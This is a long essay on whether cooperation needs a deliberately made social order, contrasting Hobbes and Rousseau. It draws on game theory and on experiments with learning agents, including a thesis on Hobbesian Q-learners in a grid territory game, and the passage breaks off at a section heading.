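# Whether cooperation needs an artificial social order when the threat of antisocial acts is itself a product of society

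## What the question asks

The problem of social order is how people who could gain by robbing, cheating or attacking one another manage to live together. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), answered that they need an artificial social order, meaning a set of rules that people make on purpose, with some means of upholding them. A century later Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in *A Dissertation On the Origin and Foundation of The Inequality of Mankind*, replied that writers on the subject had attributed to nature vices that people acquire in society. If he was right, the order guards against a danger that society helped to create. Philosophers, economists and anthropologists have argued over this exchange ever since, and researchers who put many AI programs to work side by side now face a version of it.

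### One raid, two explanations

Two neighbours pick from the same small orchard. It has no fence, and they have no court to appeal to. One night, one of them takes all the fruit.

Hobbes can explain this without supposing that the raider is wicked. Two people want fruit that they cannot both have, and each knows that the other may attack first, so attacking first is a sensible precaution. Hobbes names three causes of quarrel: competition, which makes people attack for gain; diffidence (distrust), for safety; and glory, for reputation. He says the desires behind these attacks "are in themselves no sin". The neighbours lack a common power they both fear. Philosophers call this a state of nature, an imagined condition in which agents have no common authority over them.

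Rousseau would ask how the raider came to want a whole orchard. He grants that one man in the state of nature might seize fruit that another had gathered, but the loser would go to the next tree and both would forget the matter. A fight over food becomes a raid only when people have possessions, depend on others and habitually compare themselves with one another. He calls this habit of comparison egoism, a feeling that arises in society and "leads each individual to make more of himself than of any other".

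The same disagreement arises over software. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) built a game in which two programs collect apples on a grid. Each apple is worth one point and grows back after a delay. Each program can also fire a beam. Two hits remove the other program from the game for a while, but hits earn no points. If one program starts firing, a follower of Hobbes will point to two programs sharing one patch of apples with nothing to restrain them, while a critic will point to the people who wrote the scoring rule and decided how fast apples grow back. Both descriptions are accurate, which is partly why the dispute has lasted.

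### Two claims, four positions

People in this dispute tend to conflate two claims. The *origin claim* holds that destructive self-interest arises only from social institutions. The *necessity claim* holds that lasting cooperation requires an artificial social order. A person can accept or deny each separately.

| | Accepts the necessity claim | Denies the necessity claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepts the origin claim** | Society breeds the threat, and people now need made rules to contain it (Rousseau) | Society breeds the threat, so removing the institutions responsible would let people cooperate without a made order |
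| **Denies the origin claim** | The threat exists without society, and only a made order contains it (Hobbes) | The threat exists without society, but repeated dealings, reputation and custom can contain it |

Rousseau agrees with his opponent that laws are necessary, writing that the passions in question "are the work of society, and have made laws necessary". He agrees grudgingly, because he also suspects that some of the evils arose together with the laws, in which case checking them is the least that the laws should do.

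Even if society produces the threat of antisocial acts, cooperation may still need an artificial social order, because a motive can outlast its cause. A neighbour who learned to hoard under one regime will not stop as soon as it falls. Showing that the threat does not come from society would not prove that such an order is necessary, either. Greed might be as old as the species and still do little damage between neighbours who will need each other's help at every harvest for thirty years.

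The claim that cooperation needs an artificial social order doesn't depend on a gloomy view of most people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* cites Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan, who argued that a few self-seekers can lead everybody else into self-interested behaviour. On that view, the order is needed because of the few. The same entry also gives the reply that rules designed for self-interested people may look silly and inefficient to people who could have relied on trust. The rules therefore have a drawback if the people living under them are less selfish than the rules assume, so it matters how common self-seekers are.

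Both claims are also very strong as worded. One clear case of destructive self-interest with no institution behind it would refute the origin claim, and one clear case of lasting cooperation without an artificial order would refute the necessity claim. Much of the serious argument is therefore about weaker versions, such as how much of the threat comes from institutions, or how large a group can become before unplanned cooperation fails. Even Hobbes made an exception for small families, whose concord he attributed to "natural lust".

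### Made rules and grown rules

Hobbes distinguished natural from artificial order by comparing people with bees and ants, which live together peacefully because what is good for each is good for all. The insects' agreement, he wrote, "is natural; that of men is by covenant only, which is artificial". "Artificial" here means deliberately made, not fake. Many human customs fall between the two, since they are neither inherited as instincts nor designed. They grow out of the participants' dealings with one another, so they fall outside the definition of an artificial social order.

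A second distinction, between formal and informal institutions, is independent of this one. The economic historian Douglass North (1993), in *Economic Performance through Time*, defined institutions as "the humanly devised constraints that structure human interaction". His formal constraints include laws and constitutions, and his informal ones include norms and conventions. He also counted the way people enforce these constraints as part of the institution. Hodgson (2025), in *Formal and informal institutions*, found that writers have used "formal" to mean written, designed or legal. He recommends the legal meaning, partly because North explained in a letter that courts enforce formal rules while peers enforce informal norms.

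The legal meaning is slightly too narrow for a debate that includes software, because a company that runs a marketplace where programs trade can suspend a program without going to court. Here, a formal institution is a set of explicit rules that a recognised authority enforces, and an informal institution is a shared norm or custom that the participants uphold themselves. Either kind can use sanctions, which are penalties for breaking a rule or norm.

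Whether an order is formal is a separate question from whether it is artificial. Suppose the neighbours agree on a picking rota and shun anyone who breaks it. Their rota is informal, but it counts as an artificial order because they made it on purpose. Common law is formal, since courts enforce it, but much of it accumulated case by case with no one planning the whole. A peaceful village without police is a counterexample to the view that cooperation needs formal institutions, but it is a counterexample to the necessity claim only if the villagers did not design their rules.

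### Two games

Game theorists reduce the orchard to a table. Each player chooses either to cooperate (leave the other's share alone) or to defect (raid it), without knowing what the other will choose. The first number in each cell goes to the player whose choices label the rows, and the second to the other player. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
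| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gains a player one point whatever the other does. The player gets 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. If both players defect for this reason, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the name *stag hunt* to a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can leave and catch a hare alone.

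| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the stag hunt, nobody gains by deserting a loyal partner, because cooperating brings 4 and defecting brings only 3. The risk is hunting the stag alone. If *p* is the chance that the partner cooperates, then cooperating brings 4*p* on average and defecting brings 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Cooperating is therefore better when *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives 3*p* for cooperating and 1 + 3*p* for defecting, so defecting brings 1 more however much a player trusts the partner.

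Both games are social dilemmas: each agent has a reason to defect, although all do better if all cooperate. One reason is *greed*, the gain from defecting against a cooperator. The other is *fear*, the loss a player avoids by defecting against a defector. In the prisoner's dilemma above, each is worth one point. In the stag hunt, fear is worth one point and greed is absent. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) classifies these two games alongside a third standard game, *Chicken*, which has greed without fear. Although the names suggest emotions, *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* defines them strictly as differences between payoffs, which is the safer usage for agents that may have no emotions.

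Greed and fear correspond fairly well to competition and diffidence, which raises the question of which table describes the state of nature. The philosopher David Gauthier read it as a prisoner's dilemma. *Why Hobbes’ State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game* instead models it as a stag hunt, which is another name for an assurance game. In the prisoner's dilemma an order has to change the payoffs, for instance by fining each defector more than one point, whereas in the stag hunt it may be enough to give each hunter good reason to expect the other to cooperate.

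Researchers now run both games on language models. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) includes them among five cooperation problems, and *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) uses repeated three-player versions. The second paper describes the prisoner's dilemma as a dilemma of greed and the stag hunt as one of trust. This shorthand is useful, but it leaves out the fear in the prisoner's dilemma.

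### When motives change

In the tables, the players' motives stay the same whatever rules are in force. Motives are *endogenous* when the institutions and surroundings in which an agent lives or is trained change them. The economist Samuel Bowles (1998) reviewed models and evidence and identified several ways in which economic institutions appear to shape tastes, values and psychological dispositions. In *A theory of markets, institutions, and endogenous preferences*, what people want helps to determine economic outcomes, and the structure of society in turn affects what they want.

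A stag hunt can become a prisoner's dilemma if the hunters start to mind being outdone. Suppose each subtracts half of the other's payoff from their own. Catching the stag together is then worth 2 to each of them (4 minus 2), but deserting a loyal partner is still worth 3, because the partner gets nothing. Being deserted is worth −1.5, and two hare hunters get 0.5 each. Greed now gives each hunter a reason to desert a loyal partner, even though the hunt yields the same food as before. Subtracting any share of the other's payoff that is more than a quarter but less than all of it has this effect. Goodwill works in reverse. In the original prisoner's dilemma, a player who adds more than a third of the other's payoff to their own does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

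Hobbes and Rousseau are closer on this sort of rivalry than their reputations suggest. Hobbes wrote that man's "joy consisteth in comparing himself with other men", and listed this among the reasons why people cannot live like bees. Rousseau agreed that comparison causes the harm, but held that it could not develop in people who had nobody to compare themselves with. If Rousseau is right, an institution that encourages comparison can create the dilemma that another institution then has to police.

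The political theorist Michael Taylor, in *Introduction to The Possibility of Cooperation*, argued that the state may affect "the very conditions which are supposed to make it necessary", which is a difficulty for its defenders. If living under a state changes people's preferences, he argued, it is no longer clear what it means to call the state desirable, because the answer might depend on whether we use their old preferences or their new ones.

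None of this shows that the threat of antisocial acts is a product of society. Society can shape people's motives without being the only source of the bad ones, and its institutions might just as well make people kinder.

### Agents with written motives

In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives a score and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring the highest total over time. A designer writes the scoring rule, called the *reward function*, and so fixes what the program learns to pursue. In the apple game of Leibo and colleagues, the rule gives one point per apple. We can read the programs' goal directly from that rule, which we can't do with people. The causes of their conduct are harder to trace, because the rule neither rewards nor penalises attacks, and an attacker gains only some time to pick apples without a rival. An attack would still be an *antisocial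 act*, one that benefits or protects the agent but harms others more, if the victim lost more than the attacker gained. Asking whether the attack comes from the reward function, the scarcity of apples or the presence of a second learner is a small-scale version of the origin question.

A *language-model agent* is a program in which a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text, chooses the actions. These agents often deal with one another. An agent's motives depend on the text it learned from, its later training and its prompt, so no single line contains them. The prompt is the set of written instructions the agent receives at the start of a task, and it can be very short. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, for example, uses one that tells the model to adhere to a few statements expressing certain traits. "Motive" here means whatever an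 agent's choices reliably tend towards, and implies nothing about feelings.

Artificial agents cannot show whether human greed is natural, because people made all of them. They are better suited to studying whether cooperation needs an artificial social order, since an experimenter can keep the agents' motives fixed and observe the effect of changing the rules, or keep the rules fixed and change the motives.

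### What counts as cooperation

Computer scientists disagreed about the meaning of "cooperation" at a workshop panel in 1996. *On cooperation in multi-agent systems* (Doran, Franklin and colleagues, 1997), the panel's report, records three positions. Stan Franklin used the word most broadly. He described simple robots that push pucks into piles, each moving forward until it meets an obstacle and then turning away. An observer sees teamwork, though no robot has any notion of the others, and Franklin was willing to say that agents can cooperate without intending to.

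Jim Doran also defined cooperation by agents' actions, but more strictly. On his definition, agents cooperate when their actions tend to achieve a shared goal that none could reach alone, or when an agent's actions help to achieve other agents' goals as well as its own. Timothy Norman's definition is stricter still, because it requires the parties to intend to act together. Two people who paint the same house are not cooperating, in Norman's sense, if neither cares that the other is painting it too. Nor is a lorry driver who changes lanes to reach an exit and happens to let a car past.

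Cooperation here is a matter of behaviour, in a sense close to Doran's. An agent cooperates when it acts in the way that leaves everyone better off if all do the same, as in the "cooperate" rows of the two tables. An observer can apply that test to villagers, apple-picking programs and language models alike, whereas joint intention is hard to establish even between people. But as Norman's lorry driver illustrates, the test cannot distinguish a neighbour who leaves the orchard alone out of goodwill from one who does so for fear of a fine, as long as someone can collect the fine.

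## Hobbes's case that order must be made, and a test with learning agents

Hobbes argued in chapters 13 to 17 of *Leviathan* that without someone to collect that fine, even well-meaning neighbours would end up raiding each other. He meant the argument to work like a proof in geometry, so anyone who rejects the conclusion should be able to name the step that fails.

### Why waiting is dangerous

Hobbes begins Chapter 13, *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, by arguing that people are naturally equal. Some are stronger than others, but nobody is strong enough to be safe, because the weakest person can kill the strongest by stealth or with the help of others. He thinks people are even more equal in good sense, because nearly everyone is content with their share of it.

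Equal ability gives people equal hope of getting what they want, so neither of two rivals has an obvious reason to give way. Someone who plants a field can therefore expect others to band together and take the crop, and perhaps the planter's life or liberty. The raiders then face the same danger from others.

Much of the argument rests on Hobbes's claim that a cautious person should strike first and go on mastering other people until nobody left is powerful enough to be a threat. Standing guard isn't enough, he argues, because some people enjoy conquest and will grow stronger while the cautious stay at home. According to a note in Michael Moehler's *Why Hobbes’ State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka objected that people who always attack first become the first ones others want to eliminate. Hobbes cannot easily dismiss this objection, since he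 has just said that the weak can combine against the strong.

The third cause of quarrel, glory, does not depend on scarce goods. People want others to value them as highly as they value themselves, and with no power to restrain them they will fight over a smile or a difference of opinion. Boucher (2024), in *Hobbes, the State of Nature and the human predicament*, traces Hobbes's three causes to the Greek historian Thucydides, whose work Hobbes had translated. In that history, Athenian envoys say their city keeps its empire for honour, fear and profit. If Boucher is right, Hobbes based his account of individuals partly on the conduct of states.

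Hobbes calls the result war, by which he means any period in which everyone knows that the others are ready to fight and has no assurance that they won't. He compares it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. Two neighbours can be at war without ever exchanging a blow. Much of the harm is that they have little reason to plant, build or trade, because someone else will probably take the proceeds.

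As evidence, Hobbes points to people who lock their doors and chests even though laws and armed officers protect them. He also cites civil wars, kings with their guns on one another's frontiers, and peoples in America who, he believed, had no government beyond the family. Only the American example concerns people who grew up outside a state, and critics such as the political theorist C. B. Macpherson concluded that Hobbes had described members of his own society with the law removed. The example of the kings is also awkward, because Hobbes admits that their rivalry doesn't bring the misery of the state of nature, since they protect their subjects' industry. So at least some agents can live tolerably with no authority above them.

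### Why promises are not enough

People in this condition can see that it is bad for all of them. They fear death and want a comfortable life, and they can work out terms of peace by reasoning. In chapter 14, *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*, Hobbes argues that each person should give up the right to take anything they like, provided that others are willing to do the same. Nobody has a duty to give it up alone, because that would make them prey to everyone else.

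One party to an agreement usually has to go first. Suppose one neighbour helps with the other's harvest this week in return for help next week. The first to work has no assurance that the second will, and Hobbes holds that any reasonable suspicion makes such an agreement void. He considers two motives that might strengthen a promise, pride in keeping one's word, which he thinks too rare to rely on, and fear of the consequences of breaking it. Fear of God exists before there is any government, which is why people swear oaths, but most people fear other people more. In the state of nature, fear of other people is too weak to hold anyone to a promise, since nobody knows who is stronger until they have fought. Once a common power exists, the suspicion is no longer reasonable and the first neighbour is obliged to start work.

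Chapter 15, *Of Other Laws of Nature*, requires the punishment to be greater than the benefit people expect from breaking the agreement. If the authority misses some offences, the punishment must be larger still. For example, when it catches one cheat in four, the fine must be more than four times the gain from cheating.

Hobbes then takes up an objection from a character he calls the fool, who sees no reason to keep an agreement when breaking it would benefit him. Hobbes replies that nobody survives a war without allies, and that a person who openly breaks agreements can find allies only if they misjudge him, which he can't count on. Hobbes applies this argument to cases where the other party has already done their part, or where some power can enforce the agreement.

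This reply creates a problem for the rest of the argument. If the second neighbour will keep his word because he fears losing allies, then the first has some reason to trust him, and they can exchange help without a sovereign. Hobbes could answer that others may not hear of a betrayal, or that a small alliance can't protect anyone for long. But both answers depend on circumstances, and people who think repeated dealings can sustain cooperation will say that circumstances are often more favourable.

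### Bees, ants and an artificial man

In chapter 17, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, Hobbes rejects three arrangements that lack a lasting common power. A small band isn't safe, because a few extra attackers can defeat it. A crowd in which everyone follows their own judgment isn't safe either, because its members get in one another's way and a smaller united force can beat them. People who unite for a single war fall out once the enemy has gone.

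Hobbes also says what would prove him wrong. He writes that if a great multitude could keep the rules of justice with no common power over them, we might as well suppose that all mankind could, and then there would be no need for government. This doesn't follow, since a custom that holds among five hundred villagers might fail among five million strangers.

Bees and ants appear to be a counterexample to Hobbes's claim that order must be made, but he gives six reasons why people cannot copy them. Besides the contrast between natural and artificial agreement, and the human love of comparison, he says that insects don't compete for honour, don't imagine that they could run the hive better, can't use words to make good look evil, and don't take offence while they are comfortable. Much of this list presupposes society. People can't complain about how common business is managed until they have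 common business, and misleading speech needs an audience. Someone who thinks the threat of antisocial acts is a product of society could therefore accept nearly the whole list.

Hobbes's remedy is for people to agree with one another to hand their power to one person or assembly, whose decisions then count as their own. In his introduction, he describes the resulting state as an artificial man, which people create by art just as God made the natural world. Boucher, borrowing a label from the philosopher Michael Oakeshott, places Hobbes in a tradition of "Will and Artifice", in which people create society by choice rather than copying it from a divine plan. The choice need not be free. Hobbes says that a conqueror who spares the defeated in return for obedience also founds a commonwealth, so an artificial order in his sense can be one that a single party designed and the rest accepted under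 threat of death.

### How moderate people come to attack

Hobbes distinguishes people who enjoy conquest from those who "would be glad to be at ease within modest bounds". Schaefer and Sohn (2021), in *Unravelling into war*, call the first group dominators. They point out that Hobbes derives war from scarcity and distrust before he mentions dominators, so dominators make the problem worse but are not its root cause.

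For a moderate, the state of nature is a stag hunt. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperation pays only if the chance that the other person cooperates is at least one half. That figure depends on the payoffs, and a general rule shows how:

threshold = *F* / (*F* + *L*)

Here *F* is fear, measured in points as before, and *L* is what a player loses by deserting a loyal partner. Both were 1 in the earlier table. In Moehler's paper, *F* is 2 and *L* is 1, so the threshold is two thirds. If being the only cooperator means death, scored at, say, −20 instead of 0, then *F* is 21 and the threshold is 21/22, or about 95 per cent. A moderate who loses little by attacking a friend but would die by trusting an enemy will attack even if only one stranger in twenty is dangerous.

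Moderates also have to worry about one another. Suppose that ten of a hundred neighbours will raid whatever happens. Twenty will hold off only if they expect at least 95 per cent of the others to do so, thirty need 80 per cent, and the remaining forty need 50 per cent. Everyone knows all this. At most ninety can be peaceful, so the twenty who need 95 per cent raid. That leaves seventy, which is too few for the thirty who need 80 per cent. Once those thirty raid, the last forty are too few to meet their own threshold, so they raid too, although all ninety would have preferred peace. Without the original ten, the other ninety could have remained peaceful.

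Several game theorists have tried to establish how many dominators it takes to cause war. In their survey of this work, Schaefer and Sohn report that Peter Vanderschraaf's simulations tend towards war with even a tiny proportion of dominators. In Hun Chung's model, war requires either a substantial share of dominators or people who put an almost unlimited value on their own lives. Schaefer and Sohn's own model requires no dominators. Its players care about how much they have relative to others but don't know how strongly others care about this, and as a result they stop trusting each other.

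Moehler reads the state of nature as a stag hunt and holds that prudent people there already want peace, so the sovereign only has to make them trust one another. The philosopher Brian Skyrms also considers the stag hunt a better model of the social contract than the prisoner's dilemma, partly because a prisoner's dilemma repeated for long enough can turn into a stag hunt.

Schaefer and Sohn object that a stag hunt doesn't prove what Hobbes wanted to. Everyone defecting is a stable outcome, but so is everyone cooperating, and nothing in the game determines which will occur. Real people can also talk, signal their intentions or take turns, which makes everyone defecting less likely. They add that Moehler has to exclude the dominators, whom Hobbes plainly includes.

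These objections seem right, and they weaken the case for an absolute sovereign. If most people are moderates, anything that makes their peaceful intentions credible might be enough, including a custom that nobody designed. Dominators still need deterring, though perhaps not by an all-seeing authority. In an example in Moehler's notes, a cheat gains 6 if nobody notices and −2 if the sovereign finds out and has him killed. With a 3/8 chance of detection, cheating is worth 3 on average, less than the 4 that comes from mutual cooperation. Any chance of detection above 1/4 would make cheating worth less than cooperating. But the penalty here is death, and milder penalties would require a higher chance of detection.

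### The Civilization Game

In *Escaping the State of Nature*, a Harvard undergraduate thesis, Long (2019) turned Hobbes's argument into a computer experiment. Long argues that learning programs closely fit Hobbes's picture of human beings because they are machines with no conscience that pursue their own reward, and agents that run the same code are equal in ability. Long concedes that the programs have no counterpart to passions such as vainglory, so the experiment covers competition and distrust but not glory.

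Four agents start at the corners of a four-by-four grid and take turns moving one square. Each square an agent visits becomes its territory. On its turn, an agent receives one point for every square it holds, which Long calls farming. Moving onto another agent's territory earns a bonus of 10 points, and the victim loses 25 points on its next turn. An invasion therefore destroys a net 15 points, which makes it an antisocial act in the sense defined earlier. Agents may stand still only when they have no legal move, so an agent that farms peacefully has to move back and forth between squares it already owns.

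The agents learn by a standard method called *Q-learning*. Each keeps a table that estimates how much every action is worth in every situation, and after each move it revises the relevant entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + γ × value of the best next action)

Long set the learning rate, α, to 0.5, so each revision moved the estimate halfway to the new figure. The discount factor, γ, was 0.99, so the agents were not designed to be short-sighted. A point received a hundred steps later still counted for more than a third of a point received immediately.

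Long then added three mechanisms to make what the thesis calls Hobbesian Q-learners:

- **Shared updates.** When one agent learns from a move, the other three revise their own tables as if they had made the same move from the same position. Long describes this as a sort of empathy and intends it to reduce distrust.
- **A majority vote.** After each round, the agents vote on whether to "defer" to a Sovereign. If at least three of the four vote to defer, all of them must do so until the next vote.
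- **Sovereign rewards.** After a successful vote, every agent receives 10 points, including any that voted against. After a failed vote, those that voted to defer lose 10 points.

The thesis gives some of these payoffs inconsistently. One caption swaps the invasion figures, giving a bonus of 25 and a penalty of 10, and the results chapter gives the reward for a successful vote as 15. The values listed above match the formulas, which are safer to rely on.

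Long ran the game for 250,000 steps, three times for each kind of agent. Ordinary Q-learners improved slowly and erratically, and their collective score rose above zero only a few times. The Hobbesian learners quickly reached a high score. They voted to defer more and more reliably, and their invasions fell to zero.

### What the agents learned

After a successful vote, the rules prevent any invasion until the next vote, because agents can only defer and an agent that defers doesn't move. Zero invasions therefore shows that the agents learned to keep voting for a freeze, which is an achievement because nothing forced them to, but not that they learned to leave each other alone while free to invade. Subjects of Hobbes's sovereign, by contrast, can still steal but refrain because they fear punishment.

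Long's Sovereign penalizes not invaders but agents that voted to defer when too few others did, which Long means to represent the danger of disarming alone. The vote is therefore itself a stag hunt. If we count only the Sovereign's payoffs, an agent does better by voting to defer when each of the others does so with a probability above roughly 0.56. Hobbes has a similar problem, because people who can't trust one another to keep a promise must trust one another enough to set up the power that enforces promises.

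The reward for success is also large. If four agents divide the sixteen squares equally, each earns 4 points a round from farming and 10 from the vote. The agents may have been learning to collect a subsidy that no agent had to contribute to, with peace as a side effect.

Long tested the mechanisms only as a package, so it's hard to tell which of them produced the result. The comparison with ordinary Q-learners was also uneven. They could vote too, and received the Sovereign's reward when a vote succeeded, but Long's program didn't let them learn from it. They also got less practice. The game has about 67 million possible states by the thesis's count, so a run of 250,000 steps can visit fewer than 1 in 250 of them. Hobbesian learners shared updates, so each got about four times as many from the same play. A freeze leaves the board unchanged, so those updates would also have been concentrated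 on a few familiar positions. The ordinary agents' failure to settle down might be due to inexperience as much as to a conflict of interests.

Long also tried to find out which of the standard games the Civilization Game resembles, by matching trained agents in pairs for 100,000 steps. Hobbesian learners played the part of cooperators and ordinary learners the part of defectors. One run gave these average payoffs:

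| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 0.459, 0.459 | 0.426, 0.446 |
| **Defect** | 0.446, 0.426 | 0.455, 0.455 |

Fear is 0.029 here and greed is negative, so the game is a stag hunt, with a threshold of about 0.69. Ten of fifteen further runs gave the same result, which Long presents as support for the assurance reading.

The support is thin, because mutual cooperation is worth 0.459 and mutual defection 0.455, a difference of less than one per cent. Hobbes's war leaves people with no farming, no trade and a constant fear of death, whereas these agents do almost as well when they all defect as when they all cooperate. With gaps this small, chance can change the type of game, and in a third of the runs it did produce some greed. Long also mentions bonuses for deferring when discussing the payoffs, which suggests that the agents could still vote during these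 matches. If so, the table describes a world that already has a Sovereign, and we can't use it to learn what the state of nature is like.

A better experiment would leave the agents free to move and fine those that invade. Hobbes's rule would require the fine to exceed 10 points plus whatever the captured square yields afterwards, and an experimenter could lower it gradually to see when peace breaks down. Long suggests something similar, with rewards and punishments that apply only part of the time. He also proposes making the Sovereign a separate agent, because in the thesis it is part of the game's rules and so can't be bribed, make mistakes or turn on its subjects. A later simulation called Artificial Leviathan put language-model agents in the roles that Long gave to Q-learners.

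Even in an improved version, the threat would still come from Long's design. The agents invade because the reward function gives them 10 points for invading, and Long then gives them 10 points to stop. Long observes that raising the invasion bonus relative to the penalty can turn the game from a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, so how much greed the agents face depends on numbers the designer chose. Without the bonus, an invader would gain only a square worth one point a turn, and might find it easier to farm.

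## The case that society creates the threat it guards against

Rousseau thought that Hobbes had assumed the threat of antisocial acts from the start, by giving natural man passions that come from society. The *Discourse on Inequality* therefore begins with a human being without anything that depends on living with others.

Rousseau's argument is a thought experiment. He sets the facts aside, compares his reasoning to physicists' conjectures about how the earth formed, and allows that the condition he describes may never have existed. The argument can show at most that war doesn't follow from human nature alone, and it isn't evidence of how early humans behaved.

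### Self-preservation and pity

Rousseau finds two principles at work in people before they can reason. One is concern for their own preservation, and the other is a reluctance to see any creature suffer, especially another human being. He doesn't assume that they like company. In his account, they live scattered through the forest, eat under an oak, drink from the nearest stream, and might meet the same person twice in a lifetime.

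Hobbes's three causes of quarrel would rarely lead people like this to fight. They seldom compete, because they can always find another tree. Distrust requires foresight, and they hardly think in the morning about what they will need in the evening. Glory requires an audience, which they rarely have. Rousseau says they are not wicked precisely because they don't know what it is to be good, so their peacefulness doesn't come from virtue.

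People in Rousseau's state of nature can't easily dominate one another either. Anyone who wanted to live off another person's work would have to watch his captive day and night, because the captive could escape into the trees as soon as his captor stopped paying attention. People become easy to enslave once they depend on one another. Rousseau uses the same point against Hobbes's remark that a wicked man is a robust child. A strong child who still depended on others might well hit his mother for being slow to nurse him, but in the state of nature people stop depending on others before they grow strong.

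Rousseau argues that pity restrained people before law and morals did. He mentions horses that avoid treading on a living body, theatre audiences who weep for strangers, and street fights in which market women separate the fighters while prudent people walk away. He thinks reasoning weakens pity by giving people excuses to ignore others' pain. The human examples are weak evidence of what is natural, since theatregoers and market women grew up in society.

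Rousseau also puts a condition on pity. It stops a strong man from robbing a child or a sick old man if he hopes to find food elsewhere. In a famine, presumably, he would rob them. Peace in Rousseau's state of nature therefore depends at least as much on fertile land and a sparse population as on good nature. Hobbes could accept much of this account and still ask what happens when food runs out.

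### Two kinds of self-love

In a note, Rousseau separates two feelings that the English word "self-love" covers. *Amour de soi* is every animal's concern for its own preservation. People can satisfy it without reference to anyone else, as when they eat. *Amour-propre* is the egoism that comes from comparing oneself with others, which he calls "only a relative feeling, something artificial and born in society".

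The two feelings lead to different reactions to a theft. A person with only *amour de soi* treats the loss of his dinner as a natural event, as if an animal had taken it. Before fighting, he compares the difficulty of winning with the difficulty of finding food elsewhere. If walking to another tree takes 1 unit of effort and fighting takes 3, he walks. Now suppose the fruit is the same, but neighbours are watching, and the humiliation of backing down would be as bad for him as 4 units of effort. Walking away is then as bad as 5 units of effort, while fighting still takes 3, so he fights.

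*Amour-propre* isn't always destructive. McCabe explains in *Jean-Jacques Rousseau on Human Nature* that it is competitive because we can't all be the best dancer, but that it becomes harmful only when it is "inflamed". McCabe relies partly on Rousseau's later book *Emile*, where Rousseau writes that the feeling becomes good or bad depending on how people apply it. The *Discourse* is harsher, though even there Rousseau credits the desire for distinction with some of our virtues. A society reformed to teach people to want equal respect rather than first place would give them less to fight about, because everyone can have equal respect at once.

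### From huts to a state of war

The second half of the *Discourse* is a conjectural history of how people changed. Hard winters, barren years and a growing population pushed them to invent tools. They built huts and began to live in families, which introduced "a form of property". Rousseau concedes that this perhaps also led to many quarrels, but a weak man usually found it safer to build his own hut than to seize someone else's.

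According to Rousseau, neighbours then began to gather around a large tree to sing and dance. Each watched the others and wanted to be watched. The best singers and the most handsome dancers won esteem, which led to vanity, scorn, shame and envy. People came to see injuries as insults, so they took terrible revenge and "grew bloody and cruel". Rousseau thought most of the peoples whom Europeans called savage had reached this stage, and that writers who believed humans were naturally cruel had mistaken it for humanity's original state. He still considered it the happiest period in human history. It had no laws, and fear of revenge kept people in check.

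In the *Discourse on Inequality*, Rousseau argues that ironworking and farming ended people's early independence. Smiths needed farmers to feed them, and farmers needed iron. Once people saw that one man could profit from holding provisions for two, they came to depend on each other's labour. Farmers divided up the land, and small differences in strength and skill grew into large differences in wealth. When estates covered all the land, nobody could enlarge one without taking land from a neighbour. The rich discovered the pleasure of giving orders, the poor had to beg or steal, and society fell into "the most horrible state of war".

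Hobbes and Rousseau both place a war before the first government. Hobbes thinks people start in this war, while Rousseau thinks it comes late and is caused by property. In Rousseau's account, the rich have the most to lose, so a rich man proposes that everyone unite under one supreme power that will protect weak and strong alike. His speech is close to Hobbes's own argument, but Rousseau presents it as a swindle. The poor agree, partly because they do have too many disputes to manage without arbitrators, and the new laws make permanent the holdings that caused the war.

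This history fits the origin claim less well than it first appears to. In it, people become cruel over insults before there are any laws, farms or imposed rules, when they have only begun to live near one another and look at each other. If institutions are constraints that people devise, as North defined them, then the first vices came from company and not from institutions. That is a more pessimistic view than the origin claim, because people would still have neighbours if they abolished every government.

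### Hobbes's people as members of a market society

In *The Political Theory of Possessive Individualism* (1962), Macpherson argued that Hobbes had described the people of an emerging market society and mistaken them for humanity in general. Theopolis Institute's *State of nature?* (2011) quotes his description of the state of nature as a "two-stage logical abstraction", in which Hobbes first imagined his contemporaries without their civil setting, then followed their inclinations to their logical conclusion, war.

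Macpherson sorted societies into three types, which he called customary, simple market and possessive market societies (Understanding Society, *Possessive individualism*, 2011). In a customary society, authority or tradition assigns people their work and rewards, so most have little opportunity to get ahead of their neighbours. In a simple market society, people sell what they produce but keep control of their own labour. In a possessive market society, people also sell their labour. Anyone with more land or money can buy the use of other people's abilities, and even people content with what they have must compete to keep it. Macpherson thought only this last model matched the universal struggle for power that Hobbes described.

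According to *Notes on CB Macpherson, The Political Theory of Possessive Individualism*, Macpherson held that Hobbes could move from human physiology to hostile behaviour only by assuming a certain model of society. His argument depends on this logical claim. But the two neighbours with the unfenced orchard can end up at war through scarcity and distrust, even though neither hires labour or sells anything. Hobbes's argument therefore doesn't need a market, although a market may well make such a war more likely.

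Macpherson is more persuasive about where Hobbes got his impressions. Hobbes wrote that a man's worth is his price, meaning what others would give for the use of his power, an idea that comes more easily in a country where employers hire workers by the day. But if Boucher is right that Hobbes found his three causes of quarrel in Thucydides, they are some two thousand years older than the society that supposedly produced them, although Athens was a trading city too.

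### Crime, property and the law

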